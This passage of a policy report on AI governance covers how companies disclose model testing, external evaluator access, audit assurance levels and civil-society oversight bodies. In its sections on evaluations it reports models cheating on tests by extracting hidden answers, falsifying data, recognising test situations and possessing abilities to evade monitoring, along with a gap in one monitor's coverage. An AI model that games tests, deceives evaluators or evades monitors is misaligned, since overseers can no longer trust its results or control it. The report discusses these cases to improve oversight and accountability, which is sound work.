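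The most persuasive evidence would be a costly decision that a company can trace to its promise, such as postponing a release because a promised test wasn't finished. An outsider would need to see the original schedule and the reason for the delay, since companies also postpone releases when a product isn't ready. As a modest start, Wang and colleagues suggest that each company report, six months after signing, what it has done about each promise and what it would have done anyway. For the White House accord, the first outside audits could provide an independent baseline if they recorded which controls each company had when it signed.

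## What openness about model testing requires

Companies use the word "transparency" for four practices, each of which lets the public check something different. A company can announce that it has tested a model, publish how it tested and what it found, let an outsider run tests, or let that outsider publish the results without the company's approval.

| What the company does | What a reader can check | What a reader can't check |
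| --- | --- | --- |
| Says that it tested the model | That the company made the claim, and when | What it tested for, how well, and what it found |
| Publishes its method and results | Whether the conclusion follows from the results, and sometimes whether other people get the same ones | Whether the company ran the tests as described or left out bad results |
| Lets an outsider run tests | That somebody else has looked, if the company names them | What the outsider found, beyond what the company chooses to report |
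| Lets the outsider publish without approval | Whether the outsider agrees with the company, and why | Anything the outsider had no time or access to examine |

During the weeks when Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card, a Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) only that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", including "assurance evaluations". This did not show which dangers Google had tested for or how the model had performed, although journalists could at least ask for the evidence.

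Readers can learn little from a published test result unless they know how it was produced. In June 2026 the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust. A company could have misled readers by publishing any one of them alone, without saying anything false.

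The freedom to publish matters most when the outsider disagrees with the company. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR read that section along with some non-public material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. People who read only Anthropic's report wouldn't have known that Anthropic had not convinced an expert reviewer, though METR's conclusion doesn't mean that the risk was high.

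Outsiders don't need permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on particular models up to September 2026 and labels each one as a partnership or having no company involvement. The three reports without company involvement all cover downloadable models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen family. METR could publish freely about these models, but it had no access to the developers' own tests or training records.

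### What a usable test report contains

A test report should give an outside expert enough detail to judge whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard with this aim for tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

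The STREAM standard has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat, how the testers built and graded the test, how they got the model to perform, how the model scored, how people scored, and how the company interpreted the results. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Only information in the report counts, so that readers don't have to piece the evidence together from several documents. The standard grades the reporting, not the test, so a company could get full marks for an honest account of a poor test, though readers would at least be able to see that the test was poor.

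Drawing on STREAM, a usable report on any dangerous ability would state:

- **Model version.** An early version may score differently from the one that customers use.
- **Date.** The report should say when testing finished and how long staff had to consider the results before release. A result that arrives the night before a launch is unlikely to delay it.
- **Elicitation.** This is the effort testers made to bring out the model's full ability, such as the tools they gave it and the number of attempts they allowed.
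- **Safeguards.** A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that it refused to answer.
- **Threshold.** The company should say which score would worry it, and whether it decided this before seeing the results.
- **Result.** A score of 50% could be alarming on a test where experts average 22%, and reassuring where novices average 60%.
- **Uncertainty.** Readers need the number of questions and runs, and the margin of error.
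- **Evaluator.** The report should say who ran the test, what they could see, who paid them and whether they could publish freely.

STREAM covers the first seven in some form, but none of its 28 criteria is about who paid the evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships.

The threshold most often needs explaining, because a test may be better at ruling out a danger than at proving it. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample answer for a multiple-choice test on fixing laboratory problems, in which an imaginary company sets the threshold in advance at 60%, the score expected of a novice with a science degree. A score below that is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A higher score is only weak evidence of that skill, since answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping with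 a real experiment. A reader who sees a score of 65% then knows that the model needs more testing.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest two ways to handle details that could help an attacker. The company can black out the names and steps in a sample question but leave enough to show the task's type and difficulty. It can also give the missing details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. A company that does this loses no marks for what it leaves out.

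This is a better arrangement than the Seoul exceptions, which let each company decide alone what to withhold, but its value depends on the wording of the statement. Readers would learn a lot from "We have seen the omitted questions and they are hard enough to support the company's conclusion", but almost nothing from "We have received the omitted material".

Filling in the checklist shouldn't take a company long, since McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Several developers already share many details of their tests with government institutes, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out, so they have done part of the work.

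### The list applied to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is long and in places unusually frank. Its four tests of whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological weapon are a fair sample, because OpenAI explains each in some detail. The tests measure practical laboratory skill, which OpenAI considers one of the main obstacles for a novice.

| Test | Questions | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Threshold |
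| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solving problems in virus experiments | 322 | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 108 | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Know-how that is rarely written down | 60 | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 156 | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI based each threshold on how well human experts did. Astra exceeded three of the four once OpenAI allowed for refusals, and the company decided to treat it as a High biological risk, the second-highest level in its framework.

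The third test shows why testers have to report how they handled safeguards. Astra refused or only partly answered about a quarter of the 60 questions. A reader who saw only the 63.3% would think the model fell well short of the experts, when it may have refused questions it could have answered. SecureBio, which wrote the virus questions, tested a pre-release version of Astra and reported 57.8%, because it leaves refused questions out of the calculation. All three figures for the virus test are legitimate, but readers can't compare them without knowing how each was calculated.

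Checked against the whole list, the card does well on thresholds and results and less well on the people who did the testing.

| Item | What the card gives | What it doesn't seem to give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Separate results in places for pre-release versions and versions without the usual refusals | The exact version used in each of the four tests |
| Date | Publication on release day, and a dated list of later corrections | When the tests finished and how long staff had to weigh them |
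| Elicitation | A general statement that OpenAI tried various prompts and tools | The prompts, tools and number of attempts in each of the four tests |
| Safeguards | Scores with and without an allowance for refusals | Little of importance |
| Threshold | A figure for each test, and the expert scores behind it | Whether OpenAI set in advance how many tests Astra had to pass |
| Result | Astra's score beside that of experts | Little of importance |
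| Uncertainty | Margins of error for some other tests, such as those on jailbreaks | A stated margin for these four |
| Evaluator | The names of several outside testers, and some details of their access | Who paid them, and whether they could publish without approval |

The missing margins of error could matter when a score is near a threshold. If the 108 questions in the second test are treated as a random sample, the margin is about nine points either way, so Astra's adjusted score of 45.4% might just reach the 54% threshold, even though OpenAI reports it as below. This uncertainty didn't affect the decision here because OpenAI had already chosen the more cautious rating.

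A more serious gap is that OpenAI doesn't name the four private organisations it asked to look for jailbreaks. According to the card, none of them found one that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, which is potentially the most reassuring outside result in the document. But without the names, outsiders can't ask the testers how long they tried, whether they found weaker jailbreaks or what they thought of the criteria. OpenAI says that its full internal report on safeguards contains information useful to attackers, but the testers' names seem unlikely to help an attacker.

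The card also illustrates the risk that a model will do well on a public test from memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI warns that the figure may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one from 2024 that it had memorized.

Testers can reduce this risk by holding back questions, as Gray Swan does. OpenAI wrote its own version of ExploitBench using only flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and it built several biology tests from unpublished laboratory results. A company can describe such a test fully and publish a few sample questions, while a trusted outsider checks the rest. Even private questions need care, because some early versions of Astra inferred from a label testers had left in the software that each question in one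 biology test had a single right answer.

### How much companies publish

Astra's card is more informative than most of what the industry publishes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of openness, from training data to a model's effects on the economy. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

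Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. The researchers introduced new indicators in 2025 and added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Much of the previous year's rise had come from companies disclosing new information in reports they wrote for the index. In 2025, the researchers had to gather the information on six of the thirteen companies themselves. The score therefore partly depends on a company's willingness to report to the index.

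Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon's score fell by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. New indicators explain only part of this decline, because some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used to train its model, but in 2025 it didn't.

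The index found that companies published many test results but little about their methods, often too little for anyone to reproduce the work. None of the thirteen companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a high score on a public test reflects ability or memorized answers.

Governments have tried to make disclosure more regular. The G7 group of large economies drew up a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the Hiroshima code, in 2023 and asked the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, to find a way to monitor it. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* opened in February 2025. Organisations answer a questionnaire about how they follow the code's eleven actions, which cover subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident reporting, and the OECD publishes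 the answers. The first round produced 25 reports.

A simpler version followed in May 2026, aimed especially at smaller businesses, and the OECD (2026) announced that more than fifty organisations had pledged to use it. By 19 November the OECD listed 35 reports published that year. Organisations that reported include the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in Korea. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI all had reports dated 2 October, while Amazon's most recent was from October 2025. Mistral had pledged to report but wasn't on the list, and Meta and xAI don't appear among the pledges or the reports.

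When many companies answer the same questions in one public place, researchers can compare their answers and see how they change. But the questionnaire covers an organisation's general practices, so it can't replace test results on each model. The OECD doesn't check what companies submit, and CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* adds that a listing isn't certification. An outsider with access would need to check whether companies do what they report.

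### Time, access and the right to publish

Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access an ordinary customer has, while a select few could examine models early or in more depth. These few worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence when they tested, what they tested and what they published.

Even the few testers given access may have very little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's written reasoning on two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long OpenAI's settings let it think. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were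 not substantial evidence either way, given these mentions and the short testing period.

A model may behave well because it identifies a situation as a likely test. This problem is harder to solve than memorised answers, and keeping the questions secret doesn't fix it. Testers need time to build more realistic situations and access to the model's reasoning to check whether it identified them as tests. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported limited testing time. It found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it couldn't complete its tests of how Astra used them when working as an agent, so it made no claim about how well monitors would catch the model overall. To OpenAI's credit, it published both sets of caveats in its system card.

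The right to publish is more contentious because evaluators see trade secrets. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR says it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and that it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

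METR defends the arrangement as a reasonable start, since a company will share more if it can make sure its secrets don't leak by accident. In the one case where the cuts are known in some detail, they seem harmless. Lucas Sato of METR listed several things it left out of an earlier public report after OpenAI's review, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist. He said none of the cuts affected the conclusions. But the public would be least likely to hear about a case in which a company used its veto.

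A contract could protect secrets without giving the company a veto. It could give the company a fixed number of days to remove only listed kinds of information, such as details of how it trained the model, and leave the conclusions to the evaluator. The evaluator would then sign a short statement on whether the cuts mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing "important to our conclusions". Readers have to trust METR on this, but that is easier than trusting what four companies say about themselves.

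Access can also change what an evaluator can say in public. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage work, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It also found some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic had missed in its own assessment, and said there might be more. A reviewer with only Anthropic's published text would have found it hard to make that point.

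Evaluators also depend on companies for access to their models. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to models and free use of them, which it also needs for its other research. An evaluator that upset a company might not be invited back, whoever paid for the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. Those measures would be more effective with the guaranteed access over several years that Nguyen and colleagues propose.

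### Saying how much an audit can prove

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants audits to be labeled with how much confidence they justify. Its researchers led work by Brundage and colleagues that defines four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | Feasible in January 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Yes |
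| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Safety documents, samples of training and test logs, past incidents and staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years | The inner workings of every model, and any other area of concern | No |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Enough to detect active attempts by the company to deceive the auditor | No |

An audit at levels 1 or 2, the two lowest, can find honest mistakes but would probably miss deliberate fraud. The researchers recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count an early METR review of Anthropic's work on sabotage among the first audits to reach level 1. A company could satisfy the White House accord's promise of an outside auditor with a few weeks' work at that level. Without a label showing the audit's level, the public might assume the company had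 done much more.

The higher levels look at the whole company because a correct finding about one product can give a false impression of the rest. For example, OpenAI runs a system that watches Astra for signs that it is acting against its users' wishes and can pause it. The system doesn't cover one of the interfaces for software developers, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. OpenAI discloses this and gives its reason, but an auditor who tested only ChatGPT could easily have written that monitoring was in place and left readers to assume it applied everywhere.

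Audits also go out of date. A company may change a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues propose that each report list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, so that the conclusions lapse automatically when a condition changes.

The proposal has some weaknesses. Several of its authors work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, including METR and Apollo, and they naturally think it should grow. Nobody knows yet what a level 3 audit would cost. The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator. The authors say companies and auditors "can" publish a shortened version, so they could also choose not to. A label would help the public only if a company had to publish it together with the auditor's conclusions.

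### Protection for testers whom nobody invited

Outsiders find many flaws by trying things the company didn't think of. A researcher who checks whether a chatbot will explain how to poison a water supply may be breaking the company's terms of service, even if her reasons are good. The company could close her account or threaten to sue, and as the study of the White House commitments noted, this risk discourages some people from looking for flaws.

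*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks companies to make two promises. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith, public-interest research from legal action by the company if the researcher followed the established rules for reporting security flaws. A technical safe harbor would stop the company from closing the researcher's account for that research. The most important condition is that the company can't be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. A company embarrassed by a finding would be tempted to decide that the researcher had acted in bad faith.

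The protection would depend on what people did, so criminals couldn't qualify just by claiming to be researchers. It would cover someone who told the company about a flaw privately and gave it time to fix it, but not someone who sold the flaw or used it to read strangers' conversations. An outside panel could use the account's records to settle doubtful cases. Brundage and colleagues would likewise limit protection to testers who follow established best practices, and want policymakers to design it so that it doesn't leave a gap in liability.

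A company's promise not to sue researchers binds only that company. A prosecutor could still bring charges, and another business could still sue if a researcher reached its system by accident, so full protection would need a change in the law. Researchers who test without an invitation also can't see a model before release or switch off its filters, but they can choose their own questions and publish the answers without anyone's approval.

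## What part civil society has had, and what it could have

Outside testers can show that a model is dangerous, but its maker still decides whether to release it. Civil society groups have had very little say in such decisions, because companies and governments have mostly just informed them or asked for their comments. The Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded in 2016, gives nonprofits half the seats on its board, but it has no authority over its member companies. Some other industries have given such groups more power. Environmental and social groups hold two thirds of the votes in a body that certifies wood and paper, and garment unions signed a safety contract with clothing brands that the unions could enforce in court.

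### Six degrees of participation

Outsiders can take part in a company's decisions to six degrees, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Degree | What a group can do | Nearest example in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Being informed | Read about a decision | The White House accord, whose text and signatories are public |
| Being consulted | Comment before somebody else decides | The drafting of the European code of practice |
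| Sitting as an observer | Attend meetings and hear the arguments | Possibly the September 2026 summit at Dumfries House |
| Being a member | Belong to the body and propose changes | The nonprofit partners of the Partnership on AI |
| Having a vote | Help decide, and sometimes block | Nonprofit directors of the Partnership on AI, on its own strategy |
| Having a right to complain and get an answer | Make a company respond when it breaks a rule | Copyright holders under the European code |

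Suppose Company A is about to release a chatbot that teenagers will use, and a children's charity thinks its age check is too weak. If Company A only informs the charity, the charity reads about the check in the system card. If Company A consults it, the charity sends in its objections but may never hear back. As an observer, it might hear an engineer admit that the check misses one child in five, but could do nothing about it. As a member, it could propose a stricter check, and with a vote, it could oppose the release, though it might lose. With a right to complain, it could take its evidence after the release to an independent panel, which would have to reply with reasons by a set date.

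The right to complain comes last because a group can use it without first winning over a majority. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public needs to be able to contest decisions collectively, to guard against those that are mistaken or shut people out. The order isn't strict, though, because a complaint usually comes after the harm and may be weaker than a vote if the company rules on complaints against itself. Copyright holders have only this weaker form of the right, because under the European code they complain to the company itself.

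Most of what AI companies have offered civil society is in the first two rows of the table. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, publishes guidance and takes comments on some of it.

### Who counts as civil society, and who chooses its representatives

The Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists a wide range of nonprofit partners. They include the American Civil Liberties Union, the free-expression group Article 19 and United for Respect, which campaigns for retail workers, but also Google's charitable arm, Google.org, and a foundation linked to the software industry's trade association. Nonprofit status doesn't distinguish advocacy groups from those tied to industry, and the Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit too. It is more useful to ask who funds a group and who can dismiss its leaders.

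An independent group may still not speak for the people a decision affects. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviewed 40 multi-stakeholder bodies, in which companies share decisions with others. Among those that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body, 98% included both industry and civil society, but only 13% included people from affected populations, such as farm workers or communities near a mine. In AI, a policy institute in Washington might be expert in cyber risk but know very little about how chatbots affect lonely teenagers.

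How representatives are chosen also matters. If a company picks the charity, it can pick one it already funds. At the Partnership on AI, companies hold half the seats on the board that approves each new partner. Members of the Global Network Initiative, a human rights body for technology companies, elect its board. Union members can vote out leaders who get too friendly with an employer, but it is hard to remove a think tank's director that way.

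The public could also take part through citizens' assemblies rather than organised groups. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes an assembly that would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI laboratories and national governments. The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation into international AI governance. Assemblies usually choose their members by lottery, so companies can't pick sympathetic ones. They suit broad questions, such as how fast AI should develop, better than the oversight of audits, because somebody has to read the reports year after year and remember what the company promised before.

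### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, and Google with its laboratory DeepMind announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016. In its founding statement, it promised to develop best practices, publish its research under an open licence and give corporate and non-corporate members equal representation on its board. It did not intend to lobby. Ralf Herbrich, then Amazon's director of machine learning, predicted that the group would "improve customer trust and benefit society" (Fortune, 2016). The founders therefore had a commercial reason to include critics, since customers may trust a group of companies more if it has independent members.

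The Partnership on AI's bylaws still require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. The first board had six of each, after Apple joined the founders. The nonprofit directors came from universities and philanthropy as well as civil society, so civil society groups alone had less than half the votes. In March 2026 the Partnership chose new board leaders from the BBC's research arm, the bank Capital One and the nonprofit sector, none of which builds frontier models.

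Directors approve the overall strategy but don't decide what individual projects conclude. This stops a company's director from softening a report that might hurt sales, but it also stops a rights group's director from toughening one. More importantly, the board governs only the Partnership. Even if all twelve original directors had voted that Facebook should change a product, Facebook could have ignored them.

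Companies supplied 53% of the Partnership's revenue in 2025 and philanthropies 47%. Company money goes to general running costs, so a company can't direct it to a particular project. That protects individual reports from interference, although the Partnership would still have to shrink if several large companies left at once.

#### Guidance on releasing models

Shortly before the Bletchley summit in 2023, the Partnership on AI (2023) published draft guidance on releasing models and asked for public comments. Civil society and academic experts had worked on it with staff from Meta, Microsoft and others. On the website for *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a company selects its type of model, how it plans to release it and whether the release is a major update. The website then lists "baseline" practices, which are a suggested minimum, and "recommended" practices, which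 go further.

Under the baseline list, a company giving away a specialised model that composes music, for example, should publish its testing methods, results and limitations, and make sure that the people who label its training data earn more than a local living wage. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments mention these workers' pay, so the wider membership probably did broaden the range of issues covered. But for this kind of model, consulting affected users is only a recommended practice, "where appropriate". For frontier models, the Partnership on AI's *PAI Model Deployment Guidance* (2023) advised a staged release, with access restricted until the company had shown that its safeguards were adequate.

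The guidance is voluntary, so the Partnership on AI has begun checking whether companies follow it. For its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), researchers read more than 150 documents from 13 model developers, looking for public information on matters such as how people use the models and what goes wrong. They found that the leading companies had made significant progress on sharing data about use, but companies outside this group had made only limited progress on reporting incidents. The public now knows more about AI's likely effects on jobs, but still can't tell how common serious incidents are. Companies also put more effort into collecting feedback about security than about wider harms.

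*Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists the 13 developers. xAI is not among them, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral are, and no single industry safety group covers all three. The report's main table grades "practice leaders" and "the rest of the field" as groups, which puts less pressure on any one company than a named score would.

#### Why Access Now left

When Access Now, a digital rights group, joined the Partnership, it wrote that it wanted to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. It resigned in October 2020, after about a year.

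In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. Access Now had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also objected to what the Partnership published. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and other technologies that allow mass surveillance, but members disagreed too widely for the Partnership's work ever to match that position.

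The disagreement over facial recognition would have arisen in almost any body that seeks consensus, because some members made or used the technology. A group that wants a ban is better off campaigning for a law. The complaint about companies' attitudes is more damaging, because a rights group's reason for taking part was to influence companies. Holding half the board seats hadn't solved this, since the board had no say over the companies' products.

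The Partnership on AI reports some effects on companies, most of them after Access Now left. *Progress Through Partnership*, its history of itself, says that Google DeepMind adopted its recommendations on the treatment of data workers in 2022. It also traces an industry project for labelling the origin of images and video to conversations at a 2019 Partnership meeting. The DeepMind case is the better evidence because a company changed a specific practice, but the account is the Partnership's own, and the company was willing to make the change.

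#### What the Partnership does now

The Partnership on AI now has more than 150 partners. In July 2026 it announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will record what they are doing to make AI trustworthy, and an annual report assessing the results (Partnership on AI, 2026). Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said the field "does not lack principles" but lacks proof. The hub will open to the public in spring 2027. It will have the same weakness as other self-reporting unless the annual report checks the entries against outside evidence. The Partnership says it will do this, using a method guided by people from inside and outside its membership.

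Frontier safety is only part of the Partnership on AI's work. In October 2026 it started a programme on AI and psychological well-being and added eight partners in mental health. Civil society has a lot to contribute on these subjects, and the Frontier Model Forum does little on them. But the Partnership has no role in the audits that the White House accord promises, and no power to demand one.

### Drafting the European code of practice

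The European Commission consulted far more people on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. It appointed 13 experts to write the text, starting in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment through plenary sessions and workshops, according to Euronews (2025). These participants included companies, academics and civil society groups. The experts led four working groups and revised the code over several drafts.

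Such a large consultation gives each participant little time. If all 1,000 had spoken for five minutes, the experts would have listened for more than 80 hours. Written comments help, but a small charity may manage only one letter, while a company with a team of lawyers can send detailed amendments to every draft.

Model developers also had a separate way to give feedback. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists "provider workshops" alongside the survey and the working groups. There is a fair case for meeting developers separately, because they have to carry out the rules and know things about their systems that they won't say in front of competitors. But they can also answer other participants' arguments in private, where those participants can't reply.

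The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl investigated the process using interviews and lobbying documents. They concluded in April 2025 that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules for advanced AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) likewise wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the campaign groups took a related complaint about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies.

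Changes in the text are better evidence of whether companies got their way than unequal access is. Rights groups objected when the drafters removed fundamental rights from the list of risks that every developer had to assess. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters reasoned that businesses building products on a model should answer for uses that infringe rights. In the final version, developers must consider a wider set of possible risks, but fundamental rights stayed off the compulsory list. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act, told the IAPP that model providers had "obtained important concessions". He also said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

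Both sides therefore gained something, and civil society had help from elected politicians who could put pressure on the Commission. The White House accord went through no such process, and nobody published a draft of it for comment.

### The public's absence from the decisions of autumn 2026

Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials are making the main decisions about AI in private meetings. Her examples are the accord and the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. The accord endorses regular meetings between rival companies but leaves the administration free to use antitrust law against any cooperation it dislikes. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, attended the signing and revealed an investigation into several signatories the next morning. Days later, Trump put him on the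 Super Intelligence Force, which manages the government's relationship with those companies.

Austin argues that these decisions don't follow public opinion, citing polls in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. She wants any governing body to be at least representative, transparent and accountable.

The rights groups that want a seat are unelected, unlike the president who brokered the accord, so a civil society seat can't replace a legislature. But voters didn't choose the six chief executives either, and they can hold an elected official to account only for what they can see. The polls show what people want from AI policy rather than whom they want to represent them, so a group that asked for a seat on the strength of the 86% would need to show that it shared those people's priorities.

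### The Global Network Initiative

Technology companies have shared a board with rights groups before, in the Global Network Initiative (GNI). In the mid-2000s, Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities data about a journalist, Shi Tao, which led to his arrest. Google censored its Chinese search engine. After two years of negotiations, companies, rights groups, investors and academics launched the GNI in October 2008. Its principles cover how companies protect privacy and free expression when governments demand users' data or the removal of content.

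The Global Network Initiative (2024) has more than 100 members and an independent chair. Companies hold half the board seats, and the other three groups share the rest. The Initiative's *Governance Charter* lets a group keep its full voting strength even when some of its seats are empty. If civil society had six seats and filled only four, each of the four directors would cast one and a half votes. This protects charities, which may struggle to spare people for board work.

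Every two or three years, an independent assessor examines each company. The Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ* describes what happens next:

1. The company can correct factual errors and suggest some redactions.
2. An accountability committee reads the report and makes an initial finding.
3. The full board, including civil society, decides whether the company has met its obligations.

This gives outsiders a vote on whether a company has kept its commitments, which no AI pledge does. But the test is lenient. Under the Global Network Initiative's *Assessment Toolkit* (2025), the test is whether the company is making "a good faith effort" to implement the principles, "with improvement over time", so a company with poor practices could pass by improving them somewhat.

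Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments* records that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo all passed in 2014. The Global Network Initiative (2016) announced that all five companies assessed in the next round also passed, and its *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* describes another favourable result. The companies may have deserved these results, since firms that join a human rights body are likely to take the subject seriously, but readers can't judge because much of the evidence is confidential. Even the assessors saw only part of it in the first round, because companies withheld some information as legally privileged, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014).

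The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, was a member of the GNI from the start until it resigned in October 2013. That summer, documents leaked from the US National Security Agency had revealed secret surveillance orders that companies could not mention even to the other groups in the GNI. In its resignation letter, the EFF (2013) wrote that it could no longer endorse joint statements about the security of products when it didn't know what governments had forced companies to do. It also did not believe that audits, "no matter how independent", would uncover secret government interference.

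The EFF credited the GNI with making the companies more aware of censorship and surveillance, and noted that many major companies now published transparency reports. It didn't accuse the companies of bad faith, but it preferred to speak under its own name. A second non-company member, a human rights centre at New York University, resigned in 2016 (Labowitz and Posner, 2016, *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*).

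An AI body could have the same problem. CAISI may give a company test findings that nobody else is allowed to see. A civil society director who approved that company's safety record would be vouching for something she couldn't check. She could protect herself by having the body state what its auditors could not examine, and by keeping the right to publish a dissent.

### The Forest Stewardship Council

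The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) gives civil society more votes than the GNI does. Environmental groups, timber businesses and community organisations founded it in 1993, after governments failed to agree on a treaty to protect forests. It writes standards for forestry and licenses the label that appears on many books and packets of printer paper.

Its members belong to an environmental, a social or an economic chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes, however many members it has, so companies can't gain control by signing up more companies. If 400 companies and 100 social groups voted, each social group's vote would count about four times as much as each company's. Each chamber splits its votes equally between members from richer and poorer countries.

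A motion at the general assembly also needs a majority within each chamber. The timber industry can't weaken a standard, and environmental groups can't impose one, if most members of the other's chamber oppose it. This slows change, but a rule that passes has support from people who usually disagree.

Companies follow the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) standards because they want its label, which some retailers require. This gives outsiders leverage. In 2015 the environmental group WWF filed a complaint against Holzindustrie Schweighofer, an Austrian timber company, over illegal wood from Romania. WWF could do this without first winning a vote of timber companies. The FSC investigated and cut its ties with Schweighofer in 2017.

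The system still has serious weaknesses. Forest owners choose and pay the firms that inspect them, as companies would under the White House accord. Greenpeace International, a founding member, left in 2018 because it thought the FSC was failing to protect forests consistently. MSI Integrity found that outside research on certification in forestry and farming gives mixed and inconclusive results. Equal chambers can give outsiders real control over the rules without ensuring that anyone follows them.

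### The Bangladesh safety accord

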